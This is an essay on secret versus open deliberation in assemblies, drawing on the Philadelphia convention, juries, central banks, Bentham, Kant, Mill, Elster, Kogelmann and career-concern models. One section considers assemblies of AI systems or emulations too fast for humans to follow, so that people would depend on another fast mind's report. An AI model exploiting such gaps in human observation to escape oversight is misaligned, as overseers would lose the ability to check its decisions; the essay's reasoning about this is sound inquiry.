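# Secret and public deliberation in assemblies, and what it implies for bodies too fast to watch

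## What can be hidden when an assembly deliberates

In May 1787, delegates from the American states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. They agreed not to disclose anything said in the room without permission. In September they proposed an entirely new constitution, and the public that had to accept or reject it knew very little about the debate behind it.

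Assemblies have long disputed whether they reason better in private or in front of the people they decide for. An audience may make members prepare more carefully and behave more honestly, but it may also make them cling to positions they no longer believe in. If a debate stays closed, or if nobody could have followed it anyway, is it enough that the members must answer for the decision afterwards?

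An assembly can show some parts of a decision and hide others, so the word "secret" is too imprecise to describe what is hidden.

### The parts of a decision

Publicity means that outsiders can learn what members said, how they voted or why they decided as they did, but the word doesn't specify which. The same is true of "transparency", a newer term. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, finds that "transparency" came into common use only in the preceding quarter century, and the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in *Negotiation in the Crisis of Democracy*, reports that the word's frequency in English books more than tripled between 1980 and 2004.

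Closed deliberation is debate that outsiders cannot hear or read while it goes on, whether or not a record appears later. *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, by the political scientist John Ferejohn (2010), distinguishes secret talk from secret voting. Closing the doors hides the arguments only from outsiders, whereas a secret ballot hides each member's choice from the other members as well.

Votes and debate need not be equally secret. The Italian parliament debated in public and, until 1988, cast many of its votes in secret. The Philadelphia delegates voted in front of one another but refused to let their own minutes record how each member had voted, as Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention* shows. Secret votes can also hide the reasons for a decision. Ferejohn describes faculty meetings, of a kind he has sat through more than once, at which colleagues praise a job candidate,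 raise few serious objections, and then vote her down by secret ballot. Nobody has to explain a vote, and nobody could do so credibly, since no one can check how anyone voted. The department can tell the candidate only that she did not get the job.

An assembly can disclose or withhold its reasons separately from its discussions and its decision. The justices of the US Supreme Court confer in private and then publish long opinions, while a jury announces its verdict without giving reasons.

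The outcome is the hardest part to hide, because people cannot obey a rule they have never heard of. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) notes that the content of a decision can seldom be kept secret, especially in law-making. Military and intelligence decisions are the usual exceptions.

The last thing an assembly can hide is that it is meeting at all. A parliament announces its sittings, but its members can first hold a pre-meeting, an unrecorded gathering where the real debate takes place before the official one. When television cameras arrived at meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, where national ministers adopt European laws, the private lunches beforehand grew much longer. De Fine Licht and Naurin repeat a complaint by former European Commissioner Margot Wallström: "we are gaining weight". An outsider who watches only the broadcast may not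 know that a pre-meeting took place.

### When outsiders find out

These parts can also become public at different times. Real-time visibility means that outsiders can follow a deliberation as it happens and have time to react before the decision takes effect. A live broadcast of a vote that binds everyone a minute later doesn't meet this definition, because viewers have too little time to respond.

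Delayed disclosure means releasing the record of a closed deliberation after a set time. The US Federal Reserve, for instance, publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. A looser arrangement leaves the date to someone else. Richter (2012) recounts in *Constitution 225* that the Philadelphia delegates gave their papers to George Washington, who was to keep them until a Congress under the new constitution gave him instructions. The official journal was published in 1819.

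How long disclosure is delayed affects what members will say. In a 2013 report on how politicians negotiate, a task force of the American Political Science Association argued that negotiators may need a guarantee of secrecy that lasts at least as long as their political careers. If it is shorter, they are likely to speak as they would in public, since an opponent could later quote a tentative offer as proof of betrayal.

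Some deliberations are kept secret permanently. In England and Wales, section 20D of the Juries Act 1974 makes it an offence to disclose what jurors said in their deliberations or how they voted, or to solicit that information, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that this ban, unlike the related offences for jurors, extends beyond the trial. It has exceptions, but an ordinary juror can never lawfully disclose the discussion.

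The timing of disclosure can also matter among members. Expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration vote without seeing one another's choices, which prevents them from copying each other. Their votes become public once everyone has voted, so no one can later deny how they voted.

Four familiar bodies combine these settings in quite different ways.

| Body | The fact of meeting | Debate | Individual votes | Reasons | Outcome |
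|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury (England and Wales) | Public | Sealed for good | Sealed for good, though the court hears the numerical split behind a majority conviction | None | Public at once |
| Conclave (cardinals electing a pope) | Public | Closed, under an oath of secrecy | Secret even from fellow cardinals | None | Public at once |
| Central bank committee (US Federal Reserve) | Public, on a calendar fixed in advance | Closed, with a transcript after about five years | Public by name the same day | Short statement the same day, fuller minutes after three weeks | Public the same day |
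| Televised parliament | Public | Live on the floor, often closed in party meetings and committees | Usually public by name soon after the vote | In the speeches | Public at once |

Any promise of later disclosure also depends on who makes and keeps the record. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish information that officials release themselves, even under a legal duty, from information that reporters or whistle-blowers reveal. Officials who control the release can embellish the record or never create one. Sweden has guaranteed public access to official documents since the eighteenth century, and its administrators got into the habit of settling matters orally. When a Swedish commission investigated in 1994 how far the country's defence authorities had cooperated with NATO during the Cold War, it had to go to London for some of the most important papers because the Stockholm archives did not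 have them.

### Answering for a decision

A body could publish everything in that table and still be accountable to no one. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences include fines, dismissal and a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that they be possible, because otherwise the official is just supplying information.

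On this definition, accountability requires openness, but also much more. In an American case in Justia's archive of court decisions, a litigant named Warger asked for a new trial after one juror's affidavit suggested that another had lied during jury selection about being impartial. The trial court refused because a federal rule of evidence bars testimony about what jurors said in their deliberations when someone challenges the verdict, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The information had come out and reached a forum with the power to act on it, but the rule barred that forum from using it.

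Accountability without an open debate is much more common. A minister defends in parliament a policy that the cabinet settled in private, and can lose office over it. But closed debate does change whom the forum can blame. A decision can pass through so many people that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If named votes are public, a forum can judge each member separately. Otherwise, it can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, or every member equally. Bovens thinks the last option is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions, except perhaps in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. A rule about recording votes therefore does much to determine who can be punished.

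Bovens treats accountability as retrospective and classes orders, budgets and incentives as forms of control, a wider category that can work in advance. He admits that the boundary is thin in practice. His example of accountability before a decision is Denmark's parliamentary committee on European affairs. Ministers may have to justify a position to the committee before they leave for Brussels, and change it if they fail to convince the committee. During a decision, outsiders can object, lobby or threaten a veto while members can still change course, but to do this they need to see the deliberation in real time. Accountability after a decision means that officials must answer for what they decided and can face consequences.

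Despite its name, the last kind can influence officials before any hearing takes place, since those who foresee a hostile one may adjust their policy to avoid it. Any case for replacing live observation with later review relies on this anticipation, which is only as strong as the officials' belief that the hearing will happen and will hurt them.

Careful selection can also reduce the need to watch and punish officials. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) contrasts control through sanctions with choosing people who already want what their constituents want and have a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, then spending relatively little on monitoring them. She argues that selection works best when officials face unpredictable decisions, must act flexibly and are hard to monitor. Choosing well is difficult, however, because the choice must be made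 before seeing the official at work.

### Seeing the debate and hearing the reasons

To explain what a forum needs to see in order to judge, Mansbridge distinguishes process transparency from rationale transparency. Process transparency lets outsiders see the deliberation itself, live or afterward. Rationale transparency gives them the reasons for a decision but keeps the deliberation closed. The Federal Reserve gives its reasons within hours and discloses its deliberations after about five years.

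The APSA task force argued that the reasons for a decision, if genuine, are in many cases all that citizens need to be informed. But the reasons may not be genuine, and often the only way to find out is to look at the process. A committee that loosens a banking rule because a donor asked for it can still publish a justification based on economic growth. De Fine Licht and Naurin add that a thoroughly sceptical citizen could dismiss any official justification as cheap talk, meaning words that prove nothing because the speaker gives up nothing by saying them.

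The two sorts are easily confused. De Fine Licht and Naurin use the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, to illustrate rationale transparency, even though anyone can watch its plenary debates live. By then, party negotiations and committees have usually settled the votes behind closed doors, and the speeches serve to persuade the public of positions already taken. Ferejohn sees a similar pattern in legislatures generally. They almost always take the final vote in the open and confine secrecy to the committees and caucuses that draft bills and set the agenda, where much of the power lies.

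### A body too fast to follow

All of these arrangements assume that an observer admitted to the gallery can keep up. A fast body is a deliberating body whose members think many times faster than the people who observe it. Its members might be AI systems or emulated people. Whole-brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, one that thinks and remembers as the original person did. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain, but an emulation on fast enough hardware could live through many subjective hours in one ordinary hour. The number of subjective hours per ordinary hour is its speed-up factor.

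Suppose an assembly that deliberates a thousand times faster than a human one meets in public, broadcasts every word, records each member's vote by name and publishes its reasons in full. It would complete the whole Philadelphia convention in about three hours. A citizen who started reading at the opening speech would still be on the first days of debate when the final vote took place, and the decision might take effect before anyone outside had formed a view of it.

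Speed can hide a debate as well as closed doors can, but the remedies differ. If an assembly meets in secret, someone has withheld the words, and a change of rules can release them. Observers of a fast assembly lack time, even though nothing has been withheld, so more access only gives them more to read. Slowing the debate would help, as would delaying the decision until people had caught up. Closed doors keep out everyone who isn't admitted, but another mind running at the assembly's speed could easily follow a debate too fast for people. People would then depend on that mind's report and have to decide whether to believe it.

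A body can be both secret and too fast to watch, which would make it harder to check than one that is only secret or only fast. A fast body that deliberates openly is the more puzzling case. To humans, it resembles a closed session whose full transcript is released as soon as the session ends. Accountability is still possible before and after the decision, but people cannot intervene during the debate. The members know from the start that people will be able to read what they say, so they might hold back as if they had an audience, even though that audience cannot interrupt. Whether they would depends on how much the prospect of being read after the vote affects them as they speak. The closest evidence comes from human committees that learned their private words would one day be published.

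## The arguments of principle for open and for closed debate

Long before anyone compared watched committees with unwatched ones, philosophers argued from principle about how an audience affects debate. Most of them used "publicity" to mean that outsiders could hear or read what members said. John Stuart Mill was thinking of votes and Immanuel Kant of the principles behind policies, but people who argue for open or closed committee meetings still draw on both.

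### Bentham's open assembly

Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist and utilitarian, wrote *Political Tactics*, a manual of procedure for legislatures, around the time France's Estates-General met in 1789. He thought representatives had private interests at odds with the public's and enough power to indulge them. He wrote that without publicity "all other checks are fruitless", a line quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on a recent defence of secrecy.

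Bentham expected open debate to restrain officials, help voters decide whom to re-elect, and make people who had followed the arguments readier to accept the law. He also thought the assembly would learn from outsiders, who might know facts that no member knew. Some objected that the public is too ignorant to judge, but he answered that people judge anyway. He argued that most people follow politics very little or borrow their opinions from the few who think for themselves, and that secrecy only deprives those few of the facts.

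He accepted that an assembly could close its doors when publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly or punish guilty ones too harshly. But he opposed making secrecy the normal practice, because he considered it "an instrument of conspiracy" (quoted in the quotation collection WIST).

He also favoured the secret ballot for ordinary voters, because a landlord who could see how his tenants voted could make them vote for his interests. But he thought a legislator's constituents ought to have a hold over him. However, a vote that constituents can see is also visible to lobbies and rich donors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) finds that there is still no clear theory of why voters should have secrecy and members of parliament should not.

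### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity. He imagined a large state that plans to absorb a small one because the small state splits its territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan was unjust.

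An official can apply the test alone, without making any deliberation public, by imagining how a rational public would respond. Passing it doesn't prove that a policy is just. The test also gives odd results when plans are actually announced. A despot too strong to resist can announce almost anything without spoiling his plans. A police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, yet few people would call the raid unjust.

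The police can pass the test if their principle is stated more generally, as a permission to surprise criminals. Publishing that principle would not defeat it, but Kant never settled how general a maxim should be, and a vague enough one can excuse nearly any secret. The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a better repair, which the Encyclopedia endorses. If publication would defeat a plan, that counts against the plan only when the people defeating it have morally good grounds. Small states have such grounds for uniting, but mafiosi have none for hiding. On this reading, a committee can meet in private and still pass Kant's test, because announcing that members will talk alone until they have a draft would not defeat the plan. A plan to have a donor write the draft would fail the test because the committee could not announce it.

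### Mill and the duty to answer

Mill went further than Bentham and wanted citizens themselves to vote openly. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he treated the vote as a trust. A voter must judge what is good for the public, and everyone the vote affects, including people who cannot vote, is entitled to see how he carries out that duty.

Mill thought publicity was valuable even if the onlookers weren't wise, and even if it did no more than "force every one to determine, before he acts, what he shall say". Someone who acts against general opinion and expects to defend himself needs good reasons, so he looks for them beforehand. This is an early statement of the discipline effect, in which people prepare and behave better because they expect others to judge them.

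John Stuart Mill conceded that where the powerful can coerce voters, the secret ballot is the smaller evil, but he believed that such coercion was declining in England. His father, James Mill, agreed that the vote was a trust but thought its secrecy did no harm, so their disagreement was over the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to keep the ballot secret even where coercion is rare. Any remaining coercion will fall on the people who most depend on others, and if coercion grows again, it may be too late to bring secrecy back.

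Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote*, rebuilt Mill's argument for open voting on the assumption that people want mainly money and the good opinion of others. In a large electorate one vote almost never decides the result, so a voter gains nothing material by choosing carefully. But neighbours who know how he voted can ask him why, and he will want to give an answer they respect. Their case holds only if a society can prevent bribery and intimidation by means other than secrecy. That condition is harder to meet in a legislature, where each vote counts for far more and is therefore more worth buying.

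### Habermas on legitimacy

Bentham and Mill valued publicity for its effects. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a decision is legitimate only if the people it binds could accept it after a discussion open to all of them, in which only the better argument counts. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys distinguishes this view from theories that treat debate as a tool for finding an answer that is correct independently of the debate. If debate is only a tool, it might work better behind closed doors. For Habermas, the conditions of the discussion define what a rational decision is, so the intelligence of the people in a closed meeting cannot make up for the exclusion of others.

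A defender of closed debate can reply that the discussion Habermas has in mind takes place across a whole society. Closing one negotiating room leaves parties, newspapers and universities free to argue about the question being negotiated. This reply holds only if they are actually arguing about that question.

### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster defends public debate without expecting speakers to be sincere. Suppose a deputy who owns vineyards wants a tariff on foreign wine. In private, he might admit to colleagues that it would make him richer. In public, he has to give a more respectable reason, perhaps that the country should protect farmers from subsidised competitors. His motive is the same, but he has now committed himself to a principle that also covers other people. When dairy farmers ask for the same protection next month, he must support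 them or look like an opportunist, even if he would rather keep cheese prices low.

Speakers avoid openly selfish arguments in front of an audience, and the demand for consistency then holds them to the reasons they gave instead. Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He adds that some speakers eventually come to believe their own speeches, because people dislike saying one thing and believing another. Even a small impartial group in the audience can lead others to imitate it, especially if nobody knows exactly who belongs to it.

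Bargainers change their language as well. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* sets out Elster's distinction between a threat, which states what the speaker will do, and a warning, which states what will happen whatever the speaker does. The threat "We will bring down the government" becomes the warning "the government may not survive this". The pressure is the same, but opponents can now ask whether the prediction is true.

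The evidence for the filter is mixed. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they argued from self-interest more often in public than in private. The sociologist Nina Eliasoph had noticed something similar among American activists, who talked about justice in private but about their own concerns in public. A likely explanation is that both groups were speaking to people who expected them to defend a particular interest. If so, the arguments that speakers avoid in public depend on what their audience finds shameful.

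The argument for open debate also depends on having a single audience. Pitseys observes that Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians have separate newspapers, broadcasters and pundits. A politician can therefore present his own side's idea of the common good to its voters, and hardly anyone who would object will hear him.

### Room to change one's mind

Advocates of closed deliberation object to the consistency that Elster values. James Madison, a delegate at Philadelphia, thought that members who had committed themselves publicly at the start would have felt bound to keep their positions, while in private they could drop opinions they no longer believed. Naurin argues that if deliberation means changing what people want, and publicity makes them stand by what they have said, then public deliberation is "something of a contradiction in terms".

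Politicians have good reason to be stubborn in public. The philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon, writing for the Independent Institute, compares them to donors who choose a famous charity over an effective one because the gift looks better. Voters tend to see a change of mind as a lack of principle, and a concession as an admission that the other side had a point. Licon adds that the people who write a bill often cannot see its flaws until a determined opponent attacks it, but inviting that attack in public makes them look weak.

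Public debate can also discourage people from raising half-formed ideas. In a 1997 case about the White House, a federal appeals court reasoned that presidential advisers would avoid novel or controversial proposals if they had to answer publicly for every option they had considered and rejected. Licon, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, argues that much expert judgement rests on trained intuition that is hard to explain to a layperson. Experts who must justify everything in public may invent simpler reasons or limit themselves to actions they can justify simply. This can misrepresent their thinking or make it worse. Closed debate avoids the problem only if experts don't also have to publish full reasons afterwards.

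An audience can also produce a conformity effect, in which officials hold back dissent or private information because they expect others to judge them.

But secrecy also leaves members free to change their minds for bad reasons. Elster, comparing Philadelphia with the revolutionary assembly in Paris, thought secrecy improved the arguments and also encouraged hard bargaining. Both happened in Italy's Constituent Assembly of 1946–47, which wrote the country's post-war constitution in closed commissions and public plenary sessions. Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, had signed a motion to confine the text to essential, concrete rules. After the Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and others attacked the motion in commission, Fanfani partly accepted Togliatti's view that a constitution should also set out a programme, and the commission settled on ambiguous wording. Damele thinks Fanfani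 could hardly have done this in the plenary.

The same commissions traded votes. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble, and the left refused. Togliatti and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro agreed to drop the word and call the family a "natural society", which each party could interpret as it liked. Togliatti then told the Communist deputies how to vote so that the phrase would pass. An outsider would have struggled to tell which of the two agreements depended more on persuasion. Giuseppe Di Vittorio, a Communist trade-union leader, objected at the time that closed commissions would exclude the people from writing their own constitution.

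### Private reasons and plebiscitory ones

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers explains why opening a debate to the public can replace one kind of bad argument with another. She credits publicity with two good effects. The Socratic effect is that speakers look for better reasons when they must face questions, and the democratic effect is that they look for reasons that concern everyone when they must address everyone.

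Secrecy weakens the democratic effect and encourages private reason, meaning arguments that appeal only to the particular interests of the people present. A mass audience weakens the Socratic effect and encourages what Chambers calls plebiscitory reason, in which speakers appeal to values that everyone shares, but in a shallow, flattering or manipulative way. In a debate over a new railway, "it will stop in both our districts" is a private reason, and "a great nation deserves great railways" is a plebiscitory one. Neither helps anyone judge whether enough passengers will use the line to justify its cost.

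Chambers thinks that members of a closed body can partly supply the democratic effect themselves by asking whether they could defend a policy to everyone it affects, which is close to Kant's test. The Socratic effect is harder to produce through imagination because it needs someone who actually raises the objection. On her account, a closed committee of like-minded people therefore does badly, and so does a speech to millions who cannot answer back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that private negotiators also need common ground and may settle on shallow reasons to find it, even with no crowd to please.

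If open and closed debate each have their own fault, an assembly might use both in turn. Elster recommends writing constitutions in closed committees followed by public plenary debate, so that members can talk seriously first and then have to defend their deals. Bentham described a Polish council of the late eighteenth century that voted on a question openly and then again in secret. A gap between the two counts would have given some idea of how many members had voted under pressure.

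### Kogelmann's closed legislature

In *Secret Government* (2021), the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues that legislators should vote by secret ballot and hold much of their debate in private, which would close far more of the process than the committee stage.

Kogelmann begins with political equality, the principle that people's influence on political decisions should depend only on their wish to take part, the quality of their arguments, their relevant expertise, or a unique position to speak for some cause. Money buys influence in violation of this principle, and he thinks it does so mainly in committee. A 1990 study by Hall and Wayman found that sympathetic members of Congress did more committee work for the dairy industry the more money they received from dairy groups.

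This trade relies on publicity. A lobbyist cannot sue a legislator who takes a contribution and does nothing, so he needs to see that she did her part. If votes are secret and committees closed, she can't prove it, and he has little reason to offer a bargain. Secrecy also removes the advantage that interest groups gain by watching the legislature more closely than the public does. A corn subsidy may cost a taxpayer only a dollar or two a year while making farmers much richer, so only the farmers pay attention. Kogelmann doubts that anyone can make taxpayers watch the legislature, and would rather prevent farmers from watching it.

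He then turns to debate. In the chapter *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021) he defends closed debate only under two conditions, an unusual form of external accountability and a particular way of selecting the participants. They answer four costs of secrecy that Astral Codex Ten lists from the book:

- People who lose a vote may suspect that nobody considered their view, and doubt the decision's legitimacy.
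- Officials may use their office for their own benefit.
- Citizens who never hear their opponents' reasons may respect them less.
- The public learns less about the problems that the legislature is trying to solve.

Kogelmann rejects the obvious remedy of publishing transcripts after some years, because research suggests that central bankers dissented less once they knew their words would come out. He prefers "testimonial accountability", under which members publish statements that explain, defend or criticise what the body decided. His model is the *Federalist* essays, in which Madison and others argued for the constitution after the Philadelphia convention. A reader may well learn more from a polished argument than from the clumsy exchange before it, and may think better of the people who made it. This is rationale transparency, and its usual weakness is that members can say they weighed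 an objection they ignored. Kogelmann accepts that, for this reason, testimony won't satisfy the losers.

Proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes, is supposed to give every sizeable group someone in the room to press its case and stop the others from serving themselves at its expense. On this view, the Philadelphia delegates could neglect slaves, women and people without property because no one from these groups was present.

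Voters in such a system could no longer check whether their representative kept a promise. They could still remove a government when their lives got worse, or elect someone whose background or convictions they trusted. Kogelmann thinks this is enough, because representatives who must prove that they kept popular promises will pander. But voters who judge by their own well-being may punish a legislature for a recession that began abroad. And a party's supporters would have only the party's word that it had fought for them in closed debate.

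### Inside the Belgian talks

Belgium elects its parliament by proportional representation, and its politicians have long experience of closed negotiation. After the election of June 2010, the country went more than five hundred days without a new federal government while parties negotiated a reform of the state. John Pitseys took part as a political adviser and came away doubting that people think more freely behind closed doors.

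He concedes much to the other side. Negotiators tried out borderline interpretations of the constitution, spoke crudely about what each party wanted, and treated proposals as things to "read and delete". He believes they could not have reached common ground otherwise.

The fate of one idea persuaded him that negotiating behind closed doors creates its own pressures. Four of the eight parties at the table, the greens and liberals from both language groups, had called for a federal electoral district, in which voters across the whole country would together elect between a tenth and a quarter of the federal representatives. Candidates would have had to campaign in both languages. Newspapers had discussed the plan at length, and none of the other four parties had explicitly rejected it. Yet the negotiators never debated it. Those with the most standing in the group kept it off the agenda, and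 others ridiculed it. Saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists, was enough to end the matter. Even the plan's supporters introduced it with "my party wants", which everyone understood to mean that they would not fight for it.

The negotiations were not fully secret, either. Leaks were so common that negotiators received copies with different spelling mistakes or missing words, so that a leaked page could be traced to its source. Some negotiators leaked partial or false information to strengthen their own position. According to Pitseys, the mood inside was at its best when the press called it terrible. The public also kept debating the federal district after the negotiators had dropped it, which weakens the argument that the rest of society can deliberate while politicians talk in private.

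Pitseys has no open negotiation to compare with this one, so he cannot show that cameras would have saved the district. A secret ballot of the kind Kogelmann wants might have done so, because the district's supporters could have backed it without losing standing. But the episode is a serious difficulty for Kogelmann's second remedy, because half the parties at the table favoured the proposal and their presence still did not get it a hearing.

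Pitseys's deeper objection applies beyond Belgium. Anyone who claims that closed debate is more rational needs a standard of rational debate, and citizens reasonably disagree about that standard. Negotiators who close the doors apply their own, and nobody outside can contest it. Pitseys therefore argues for publicity from political equality, the same value Kogelmann uses to argue for secrecy. Kogelmann worries about citizens who have more money than others, while Pitseys worries about negotiators who have more say over the terms of the debate. Pitseys would accept secrecy that left everyone's political rights equal, but he doesn't say what that would look like.

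### Justifying the secret in public

The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson offer a partial answer to this objection. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), they accept that officials may keep some things secret, provided they publicly justify the secrecy. Citizens must be able to hear and dispute the reasons for closing a debate, even if they cannot hear the debate itself.

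The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had taken the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this doctrine should itself be kept from the public. Gutmann and Thompson's condition rules out keeping the doctrine secret.

American freedom-of-information law provides a hard test. An agency normally has to say why it is withholding a document, but if the reason would give away the contents, it may refuse to confirm or deny that the document exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

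Considered as a general rule, the practice meets the condition. A legislature can openly debate which grounds justify such a refusal, and an enemy who reads the rule learns nothing about any particular file. Individual refusals are more troublesome, because a citizen who receives one cannot tell whether the agency is protecting a military secret or avoiding embarrassment. Pitseys similarly complains that citizens may approve the conditions for secrecy in closed negotiations in advance, but cannot see whether the participants respect them and won't know where to look afterwards.

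A public justification therefore needs someone who can check the particular case. For a withheld file, that can be a judge empowered to examine it in private. Bruno, who regards secrecy and transparency as complementary, likewise proposes adversarial practices for challenging secrets that officials cannot justify. A parliament that votes openly to close a committee could admit an independent observer on similar terms, with a duty to report if members used the privacy for another purpose. Citizens would still have to trust the observer, but they would no longer rely only on the people keeping the secret.

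## Formal models of committees that are watched

Mill expected an audience to make officials prepare, while Madison expected it to make them stubborn. Economists have tried to work out when each is right by modeling officials who have a simple motive, known as career concerns. These officials care what outsiders will think of their ability or loyalty. A central banker may want another term, a later job in finance or the respect of other economists. All of these depend on the opinions of outsiders, who can judge only from what they observe. The models define publicity differently, since outsiders may see results, choices, votes or the debate itself.

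### Working harder for an audience

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in a paper that circulated in 1982 and appeared in a journal in 1999. In it, a manager's results are the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows how able she is. Her employers see only the results. They cannot sign a contract that pays her for those results, but they set her next salary according to how able they now believe she is.

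After each result, the employers revise their estimate of her ability by a fixed share of the surprise. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, that share is

precision of the result ÷ (precision of the result + precision of the earlier estimate)

where precision is the inverse of the variance. Suppose luck varies as much as the employers' uncertainty about her ability. The share is then one half, so a result ten points better than expected raises their estimate by five points. If luck has only a third of that variance, the share is three quarters and the estimate rises by seven and a half. Extra effort improves her reputation more when luck obscures it less, so the more precisely outsiders observe performance, the harder she works. This is the discipline effect in its simplest form.

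The employers expect the effort and allow for it, so it doesn't fool them. She makes it anyway, because slacking would look like a lack of talent.

The same formula implies that the effect fades over time. As employers learn more about her, their estimate of her ability becomes more precise and each new result changes it less. A novice therefore has more reason to work hard than a veteran whose ability everyone knows. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

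There are also exceptions to the rule that better observation produces more effort. Jacques Crémer found that an employer who can tell that a failure was bad luck will be tempted to forgive it, so the threat to dismiss anyone who fails loses credibility.

### Acting as an able person would

Holmström's manager chooses only how hard to work, whereas committee members usually choose between policies, using private judgements. The economist Andrea Prat studied this kind of choice in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), which distinguishes between seeing the consequences of an action and seeing the action itself.

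His main example can be illustrated with a fund manager who must buy one of two shares, A or B. Only one will do well, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Half of all managers are able and half are weak, but no manager knows which kind he is. An able manager's analysis always points to A when A will win, but is no better than a coin toss when B will win. A weak manager's analysis is a coin toss in both cases.

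If investors see the return but not the holdings, a manager can impress them only by being right, so he follows his analysis. Suppose able managers are right three quarters of the time and weak ones half the time, and a manager is equally likely to be either. His overall chance of being right is then five eighths. A success raises the investors' estimate that he is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. Prat's paper gives 2/5 for the failure, an error that doesn't affect his argument.

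Now suppose the holdings are public too, and investors assume that managers follow their analysis. A manager whose analysis points to B can work out how each choice will look:

| He buys | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 |

The figures are the investors' estimates of how likely the manager is to be able. If he buys B and A wins, they know he is weak, because an able manager would never have missed A. If he buys A, he never looks worse and may look better. He therefore ignores his analysis and buys A, as does every other manager. Managers are then right only half the time, and investors can no longer tell the able ones from the weak ones because they all behave alike. Each manager conforms to what people expect an able manager to do, so this conformity effect doesn't require colleagues.

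The example depends on able managers being better at recognising A than B. If they also recognised B at least three quarters of the time, they could follow their analysis even when their actions were published, and investors would gain from the extra information. In Prat's general model, publishing actions does harm only when one judgement is much better evidence of ability than the other. This condition could apply to a bank supervisor whose reputation depends on spotting hidden trouble and who gets little credit for correctly reporting that a bank is sound.

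Investors will find it hard to keep a manager's holdings secret, because once the manager has acted, investors always gain by looking. They gain most when the manager's expectation of being seen would have done the most damage. Secrecy therefore works only if investors can commit to it in advance.

Prat also argues that officials' actions, and their intentions to act, should stay undisclosed until people can observe the consequences. A government can announce a health reform in a day, but the effects take years to appear. If voters judge the minister in the meantime, she can gain a reputation for competence by choosing what voters expect a competent minister to choose, even if her own evidence points the other way. Only the fear of visible failure deters her from doing so. Prat notes that Sweden, despite its openness, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the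 government has implemented it.

But waiting for the consequences doesn't always solve the problem. In the fund example, investors see holdings and returns together, and managers still conform. Delaying disclosure until the results are in can keep outsiders from judging too early, but officials who expect their choices to become public may still avoid those that would look bad. On this model, delayed disclosure can be safer than immediate disclosure and still lead to worse decisions than keeping the action secret permanently.

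Prat finds some indirect support in a 1992 comparison of American investment funds. Pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension managers and asked them to explain their strategies. Most mutual-fund investors looked only at annual returns. Close monitoring was one of several possible explanations, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

Seeing the consequences of decisions can also do harm. *Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that Prat's more favourable verdict on this kind of transparency depends on both kinds of mistake being equally harmful. For example, an official might think there is a 30 per cent chance of a flood, when evacuating the town costs 1 million and failing to evacuate before a flood costs 10 million. She should evacuate, because staying has an expected cost of 3 million. But if people judge her only by whether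 her forecast came true, she will predict dry weather and not evacuate, because that forecast has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

### Proving one's loyalty

The official in Prat's model wants to look competent, but a representative may care more about looking loyal. The political scientist David Stasavage modelled committees whose members represent different groups, where each member wants their own group to believe that they share its interests.

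Posturing means taking an uncompromising position to show an audience one's loyalty. In a fisheries negotiation, for example, fishermen may not know whether their minister wants the largest possible quota or would trade some of it for better relations with a neighbouring country. If the talks are public and only loyal ministers insist on the full quota, a minister who offers a compromise shows that she is disloyal. Disloyal ministers therefore insist on the full quota too. The fishermen learn nothing from this demand because both kinds of minister make it, and the talks may collapse even though both countries would have accepted a smaller quota.

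If the talks are closed, the fishermen see only the final agreement. They can't tell whether a smaller quota reflects the minister's weakness or the other side's strength, so a concession does less damage to her reputation. But they also find it harder to identify a minister who really did betray them.

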